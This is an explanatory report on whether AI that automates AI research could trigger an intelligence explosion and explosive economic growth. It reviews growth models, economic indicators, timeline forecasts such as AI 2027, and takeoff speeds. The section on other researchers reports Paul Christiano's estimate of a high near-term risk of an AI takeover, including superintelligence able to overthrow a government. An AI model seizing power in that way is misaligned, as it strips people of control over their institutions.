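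## From faster AI research to a faster economy

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it relied largely on test scores, which can rise faster without any factory or hospital working faster. Cunningham and colleagues model this gap by dividing AI's capabilities into two kinds. Narrow capabilities help improve AI itself, for example by finding a cheaper way to train the next model, while broad capabilities raise economic output.

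The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. An AI that keeps getting better at speeding up training programs will produce its successors sooner, even if none of them can manage a warehouse. AI research could therefore accelerate while the economy grows at its usual pace. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software progress has to speed up enough to more than offset any decline in how much each further software gain improves them. Cunningham and colleagues find such a decline plausible. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI may surpass people at this part of AI research while it still lacks the data to learn other practical work.

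They admit the clean division is a strong simplification. The skill that improves a training program can also improve a bank's software, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, though very unevenly.

Chan and colleagues caution that even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators need to give approval.

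### Chips, factories and robots

AI can also speed up its own development through the physical world. The table lists the feedback loops behind Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion, plus one for industry as a whole, in which robots build factories and more robots. The delays are rough figures for today's industry.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the next round | Typical delay today |
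|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers update a model or train a new one | Days to several months |
| Chip designs | Engineers design and test a chip, and existing factories make it | One to three years |
| Chip production | Builders put up new factories and fill them with specialised machines | Two to five years |
| Industry as a whole | Machines make more machines, along with the mines and power stations they need | Unknown, since people still do essential parts of the work |

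AI can shorten the thinking in each round more easily than the physical work. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and six to manufacture and test. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the round takes seven months instead of 30. Even instant design would then save only one more month, and any further savings would require changing how the factory works.

The slower loops could still matter more in the long run. Software on a fixed stock of chips must eventually run out of improvements, while factories can keep adding chips as long as they can get energy and materials. If a group of robots, mines and factories could build a complete copy of itself in two years without human help, physical production could grow by about 41% a year, and the size of the human workforce would no longer limit it.

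Machines are not yet close to reproducing themselves without human labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes one measure of industry's movement towards this: the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves with no human labour. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly.

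### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed AI as a form of automation in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but growth may stay modest because some essential tasks are hard to improve. Growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones calls the essential tasks weak links. Their effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks rather than between researchers and computers. If that elasticity is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others.

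Suppose machines do half of an economy's tasks, measured by cost, and their output, M, doubles every year. People do the other half, and their output, H, rises by 1% a year. Both start at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H). The table compares this with an elasticity of 2, where machine tasks easily replace human ones.

| Year | Machine output | Human output | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Growth that year | Total output, elasticity 2 | Growth that year |
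|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 34% | 1.46 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.05 | 2.04 | 4% | 11.2 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 1% | 273 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.22 | 2.44 | 1% | 263,000 | 100% |

With the low elasticity, total output can never be more than twice what it would be if machines had improved no faster than people. After 20 years the machines produce a million times as much as at the start, and the economy is 2.4 times as big. By then growth has fallen to 1% a year, the rate at which people improve. But the economy doubles in the first five years, so weak links don't rule out a short burst of very fast growth.

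Automating more tasks would raise the ceiling. If machines took on half of the tasks still done by people, and the displaced workers moved to the other half, the ceiling would rise fourfold, because human tasks would make up half as much of the economy and each would have twice as many workers. Automating everything would remove the ceiling. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

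In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to American data and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their view, automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened.

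In simulations of the future, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. But if AI continues the historical pattern, simulated growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060.

These dates are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also label the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier draft's figures of 4% more output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

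The speed of automation matters at least as much as the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but the blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. A model fitted to seventy years of automation by tractors, typewriters and computers can't predict how quickly AI will take over the tasks those machines left to people, but it does show that impressive progress on most tasks isn't enough for very fast growth while weak links remain.

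### When the loops add up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a much earlier date by connecting several kinds of research. Better software helps engineers design better chips, which help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

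In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress accelerates when the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds 1, and an economic loop can lift the total above that point. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8, which is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. If better AI also earns money that pays for computing power and data, and this adds 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If AI has no effect on economic output, the economic loop adds nothing and acceleration depends only on the software loop.

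In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a vertical asymptote within six years. This result conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's less than it appears to, because both allow for tasks that resist automation, but they differ greatly in how quickly machines take over those tasks.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation probably overstates the speed of progress for another reason. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them. Some discoveries have to wait for others, so suddenly adding many AI researchers would help less than the models imply. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a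 technological explosion, probably after a delay.

One economic loop is already running inside the AI industry. A better AI model brings in more customers, and their money buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their economic model can mean one company's revenue instead of a country's GDP. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of the spending. The loop doesn't require the rest of the economy to grow any faster, at least at first.

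But an industry can't grow much faster than the economy for long. If AI spending started at 2% of GDP and tripled every year while the economy stayed the same size, it would need all of GDP in about three and a half years. Local opposition may limit growth before then. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. To keep its computing power growing at the same rate, the industry will eventually need AI to raise output in the rest of the economy, or chips to become much cheaper.

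In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making goods, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. An intelligence explosion in a data centre would fall far short of automating production until its results reached factories and building sites.

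### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed looking for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he treats the economy as a combination of information and physical goods, and notes that people still need physical goods such as food. If information can easily replace physical goods in production, its share of the economy keeps growing and growth accelerates without limit. Otherwise, even very good computers eventually stop speeding up growth.

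In Nordhaus's example, the number of workers is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in American data up to about 2015. The Stanford lab now tracks three of his six tests, so the table shows both his results and the lab's.

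| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Omitted as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Omitted because the ratio could move either way |
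| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Weakly positive | Mild on two measures, strong on another |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Omitted as hard to measure |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. By extending the two positive trends, he estimated that it was about a century or more away and concluded that it was not near. He also found that consumers were, on the whole, spending a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods that were getting cheaper fastest, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year.

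The Stanford lab added its own tests, including output, interest rates and electricity generation. By July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The evidence is weaker than these labels suggest. The lab simulates how each series might have varied around its 2010 level, and calls the evidence mild if the real figure is above the 80th percentile of the simulations and strong if it is above the 95th. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 indicators would count as mild or strong. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, also continue trends that began well before today's AI.

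The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found output growth near its historical average and no break in productivity growth, the figures closest to what people mean by an economic explosion. Jones puts American growth at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Investment has changed more. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment investment is back to its level in the early 2000s, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual. The start of a boom would look roughly like this whether or not the spending pays off.

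Some benefits may be missing from the statistics. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies receive in revenue. GDP mostly leaves out such gains, as it did with free internet search. But if AI were transforming how houses, food or medicines are produced, the change would be hard to miss.

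### Does adoption take decades?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the case for explosive growth, by which they mean about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent world rate. Their main argument is that AI would let an economy buy more labour of every kind. Together with new ideas, this would restore the old feedback loop between output and population.

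The economy can grow faster without extra ideas. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year. If owners spend half of that on more machines and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 15% a year. If the price then falls to $50,000, the number grows by 40% a year, faster than any human workforce has ever grown.

Their remaining argument is about timing, where they disagree most directly with people who expect slow adoption. If automation eventually makes an economy ten times as productive, growth averages 26% a year over a ten-year transition but less than 5% over a fifty-year one.

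Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect something closer to the longer period. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Progress in the laboratory can be fast, but adoption moves only as fast as people change their habits, companies reorganise and lawmakers write new rules. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs that had been arranged around a central steam engine.

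Surveys mostly support them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that survey results conflict even on whether more people are using generative AI at work. Two surveys show use still rising towards 50% of workers, and another shows a fall. American firms expect to use only slightly more AI than they do now.

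Nordhaus considered the comparison with electricity and thought it incomplete, because steam and electricity multiplied what workers could do, whereas a superintelligent machine would replace the workers' intelligence. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for a pilot. An AI that could do a whole job might also require less reorganisation than an electric motor did, since a company could give it the same instructions and documents as a new employee. It could also plan any reorganisation that was needed. If established firms were slow to adapt, new ones that used AI from the start could undercut them.

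Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI can do a job well in tests without being reliable enough for a hospital or an airline to depend on. Someone has to find the rare failures, decide who is liable for them and persuade regulators, and much of the evidence needed for this comes only from real-world use. They also expect people to keep control of AI systems and to spend more and more of their working time supervising them. This supervision would be another weak link, though a deliberate one. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves accept that institutions matter to growth, and that this is a reason to be less confident that adding workers, human or artificial, would make growth explode.

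The surveys can't settle this, because they cover firms using AI that still needs a lot of human help. Slow adoption of an assistant is only moderate evidence about how quickly firms would adopt AI that could replace an employee. The argument from adoption also applies least to the companies that build AI. They can use a new model before they release it, and only a few other firms design or make the most advanced chips. The software and chip loops could therefore speed up while most businesses were still working out how to use the previous model.

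## Forecasts of when the transition comes and how long it takes

Forecasts of "the singularity" may refer to any of four events: human-level AI, which could do roughly everything a person can do by thinking; AI research that no longer needs people; superintelligence; or a society in which these machines have changed how most people live. These events could be far apart. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that society will take decades to absorb it. Their order could also vary, since AI could take over AI research while it was still worse than people at other work, such as running a hospital.

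### The early forecasts

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 | Missed |
| Moravec (1988) | Human-level AI on a supercomputer | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Peter Cochrane's research laboratory at British Telecom (1996) | An implanted chip that records a lifetime's experience | About 2025 | Missed |
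| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Moravec (1999) | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Broderick (2000) | A visible start to the Spike | Within 10 or 20 years | Too vague to score |
| Broderick (2000) | Upheaval | 2030 or 2050 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (2001) | AI beyond the human level | 2005 to 2020, probably about 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind (2001) | Human-level AI | Even odds by 2028 | Open |
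| Kurzweil (2005) | Machine intelligence a billion times that of all humanity | 2045 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2024) | Both of his earlier events | 2029 and 2045, unchanged | Open |

Every forecast in the table that named a clear event and has passed its deadline was wrong, though the news of 2026 could easily suggest that the forecasters were right. The others are still open, mainly because they gave later dates. Broderick's forecast of a visible start is hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as one. A program had beaten the world's best Go players by 2020, but few people outside the field thought they were watching the start of a Spike.

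Vinge gave firm dates because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that success was thirty years away. The latest date Vinge gave was 2030. AI already exceeds people at many things, but Vinge predicted that an intelligence greater than ours would drive progress, and people still make the most important contributions to training new models.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power until machines could match it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. That seems generous to Moravec. Supercomputers passed his 1988 figure for the brain, ten trillion operations a second, well before 2010, but nobody had the software to go with them. In 1999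 he postponed his date by thirty years. The method predicted hardware well. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates for AI haven't come yet, so they could still be right.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an essay in 2021 predicting how AI would develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed that essay's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. In *AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

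The scenario never quite matched the group's average forecast. Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, thought at the time that a superhuman programmer would probably arrive around 2030. The group has since revised its dates four times, mostly for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

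| Published | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Sooner by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, which automates all AI research | 2027 | 2027 |

In November, Lifland forecast full automation of AI research, which is harder to achieve than the events in the other forecasts. He now expects it two to three years before the date he gave in August for full automation of programming.

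The December 2025 revision came mainly from a better model rather than from events. The group's new central date for a superhuman programmer was three to five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before programming is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving software, and it contained a bug. Press reports treated the change as a delay to the apocalypse. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2034.

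By August the group had a simpler method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He also guessed that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. It would arrive around November 2027 if the gain doubled every three and a half months, or about May 2029 if programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August.

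The full model also let Kokotajlo extrapolate from METR's time horizons or from AI companies' revenue, and he was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. However, he chose the inputs to all three himself, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. He tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but he already had a view about the answer. His co-author Brendan Halstead, using his own inputs, gave a date more than a year later.

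The November revision came five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out from METR's figures that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group then tried several ways of extending the new evidence:

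- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
- Extending the growing share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that match the speed-up of 1.7 gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

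The update's forecasters all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a long pause would not prove them wrong.

Their evidence justifies taking 2027 seriously, but the number of methods makes it look more solid than it is. METR's estimate is very rough and covers only one company. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, 1.7 is too high. The February date is also open to doubt. When a result falls in the least likely 4% of a model's predictions, the runs that match it may be the best guide to the future, or the model may have an error that affects all its runs. Lifland and colleagues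 looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

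METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, February 2026) gives a slower forecast. Its model has eight adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Kwa made it deliberately conservative by assuming that AI never does quite all of the research and that its abilities don't start improving faster on their own. The typical run still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. But he spent only about 15 hours on the work, most of the inputs are educated guesses, and he couldn't test the model against the past because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

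### The trouble with extending a benchmark

Until this year the AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's time horizons. Kwa found that changing one input, whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last, could move the project's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One argument for easier doublings is that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. But this argument doesn't show when growth will become faster than steady doubling. With steady doubling and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's December forecast moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the faster doublings since 2024 continued.

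Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete, known as its time horizon, before it can automate programming. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. METR's latest figures are a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in about nine months and one working century in nearly four years. Because the growth is exponential, these dates are only about three years apart, which is one reason forecasters keep extrapolating from time horizons.

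For the same reason, a gap between tests and real work may delay an event by less than one would think. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmarks had implied several hours, and the figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on tests, it would close a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, or about two years. But if Naam is right that it is improving more slowly at real work, the gap is growing, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

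The measurements also have technical faults. Kokotajlo noted in December that more skilled people seemed to have set the times for METR's longer tasks, and that a model can improve on some tasks yet get a *shorter* estimated horizon because of how METR fits the curve. A trend can also depend on something temporary. He suspected that progress sped up after 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding one kind of training, and he expected progress to slow once that training used most of their computing power, but events since then have gone against that forecast.

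Checking a whole scenario avoids relying on one number, but the forecaster then has to decide how to weigh the parts. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In a debate on Second Thoughts about an earlier score, a critic pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was then only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the score mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction.

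### What other researchers expect

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This isn't a forecast of any of the four events, but a takeover would require very capable AI to exist by then. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

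Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from about 50% in September to around two-thirds by November. Part of his evidence was a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now does about 40%. Christiano has no mathematical model behind his numbers and says that any figure is a subjective opinion. He also cites METR's work at Anthropic, so his forecast and the AI Futures Project's are partly based on the same evidence.

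The best-known large survey of the field gives much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do any job. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether researchers had to estimate the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. Most of the researchers had probably not thought much about the subject. They also answered before AI agents could do useful research, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

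Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each, so their study is better at showing why people disagree. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

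Each side had a plausible explanation for the other's view, though neither explanation shows who is right. Company researchers said they had seen AI pass one supposed limit after another. One academic said that people who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked looking like crackpots. Sceptics replied that believers choose to work at AI companies, and that these companies also have investors to impress.

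The sample isn't representative, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through their own contacts and specifically looked for researchers who had published on self-improvement. The interviews are also more than a year old. One company researcher said then that if METR's trend was real, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. METR's figure of 27 hours is about three and a half doublings above the figure for the best model of August 2025.

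### How long would the transition take?

The transition could take months or much longer, whether it comes early or late. In a 2025 Forethought paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how many years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year. They assumed that AI had fully automated the work of improving AI software and that the supply of chips stayed fixed. They thought there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Recent progress has come partly from buying more chips every year, so software would have to improve enough to make up for that as well.

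Forecasts of the transition depend on how much automation speeds up research at the start, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. No company has fully automated its research, so nobody has data from one on these factors, particularly the first two.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the length of a longer period, from an automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. His estimates are higher than his model's figures of 26% and 43%, mainly because the model leaves out the help that AI could give to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

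How long the transition takes depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. In the original *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last, so the first five would take about 17 months. In the central case of the December model, with no new chips and no further gains in programming, each takes 20% longer than the last, so the first five would take about 45 months. This result is very uncertain, and doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

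In this model, short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together, since the same assumptions about how quickly AI improves affect both. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if the breakthrough came late, companies would already have many more chips, and the takeoff might be extremely fast.

The August update lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff by counting the time needed to train a new model before anyone can use an improvement. Halstead also allowed a 25% chance that, because of unknown delays, getting from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts would take at least six months. The group had only recently noticed that it was ignoring training time, so he thought it might have missed other delays.

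Christiano made one of the best-known cases for a takeoff lasting years in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that one will already be changing the world. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that people talk as if self-improvement will one day switch on, when it has already begun gradually. The present loop fits this description, since AI took over small parts of AI research before it could do the whole job.

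But a takeoff that starts gradually could still finish quickly, especially if the last human tasks are holding everything else back. Christiano's essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing at about 3%. Superintelligence in 2027 might still take years to affect output that much, because factories and habits would have to change first. If output did double in a single year before 2030, though, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

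## What the transition could offer

If the transition comes soon, its greatest benefit to people alive today may be that they live much longer. Kurzweil has promised this for decades. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman describe three "bridges". The first is existing medicine, which would keep people alive until biotechnology, the second, can do more for them. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until the third, tiny robots that can repair their bodies from inside. The plan depends on what enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity, when each year of research adds more than a year to the time people have left. Life expectancy in rich countries has typically risen by two or three months a year, so medicine would have to improve at least four times as fast.

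### Health and long life

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used to work in biology and neuroscience. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse them. He estimates that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

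Amodei's reason is that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing, that other researchers then use. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number, because the same few people often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could work on them at once.

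Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Experiments on cells and animals take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and physical laws rule some things out. An AI that behaves well must also respect people's laws and choices. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years of progress in one year. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of the essay but predicts slower progress, because he thinks institutions and laws will hold AI back more than Amodei expects.

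So far, AI has mostly shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks that protein. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that its fastest projects produce a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but that development then moves at the industry's usual pace.

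Rentosertib's results are promising but come from a small trial of 71 patients. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that this amount fell by 20.3 millilitres in the comparison group. Fewer than 20 people took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Its investigators, quoted by AJMC, called for longer and larger trials.

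Insilico gave rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The trial will test about 320 people over 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Volunteers first took the drug in late 2021, so human testing would by then have lasted eight or nine years. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

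AI has also made progress with proteins. AlphaFold predicts their shapes, and AlphaProteo designs new ones that attach to chosen targets. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thinks these narrow tools solved important problems much better than people had after decades of careful modelling. But to become a drug, a protein that attaches to its target must also reach the right part of the body, change the course of a disease and do little harm.

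Amodei expects trials to get faster as drugs get better, because much of the delay comes from measuring drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when the results are striking, as when they approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But those trials produced results quickly because many people were catching COVID at the time. If a disease takes ten years to develop, a nine-month trial can't directly show that a drug prevents it.

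Some of Amodei's forecasts are close to existing trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and a century at that pace would cut them by 87%, near the 95% he thinks possible. His forecast of a 150-year lifespan is much less well supported. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, much of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially of children, so it is weak evidence that medicine can slow ageing. Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% are better evidence, though they may not work in people.

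Confirming that a treatment lets people live to 150 would take more than ten years, but researchers could find out much sooner whether it slowed ageing. About one in twenty 80-year-olds in rich countries dies each year. If a treatment halved that rate, a trial with several thousand people would probably show the effect within a few years. Amodei thinks the field most needs reliable biological measures of ageing, which would let researchers compare treatments without waiting for differences in death rates.

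### Proofs before cures

AI may transform mathematics sooner than medicine. Chan and colleagues think it could become superhuman at mathematics long before it surpasses people at everything. One reason is that mathematics gives models fast feedback, so they can practise without waiting for laboratory results.

A correct proof is also a finished product, whereas after designing a drug, people still have to manufacture it, test it for side effects and persuade patients to take it. But a proof may do little for most people's lives until somebody finds a use for it.

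Other sciences need data that thinking can't supply. Amodei points out that particle physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might have to wait for a bigger particle accelerator, though it could help to build one. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, imagines in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He also expected AI systems to start producing new insights in 2026, and Chan and colleagues report that AI has already found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research.

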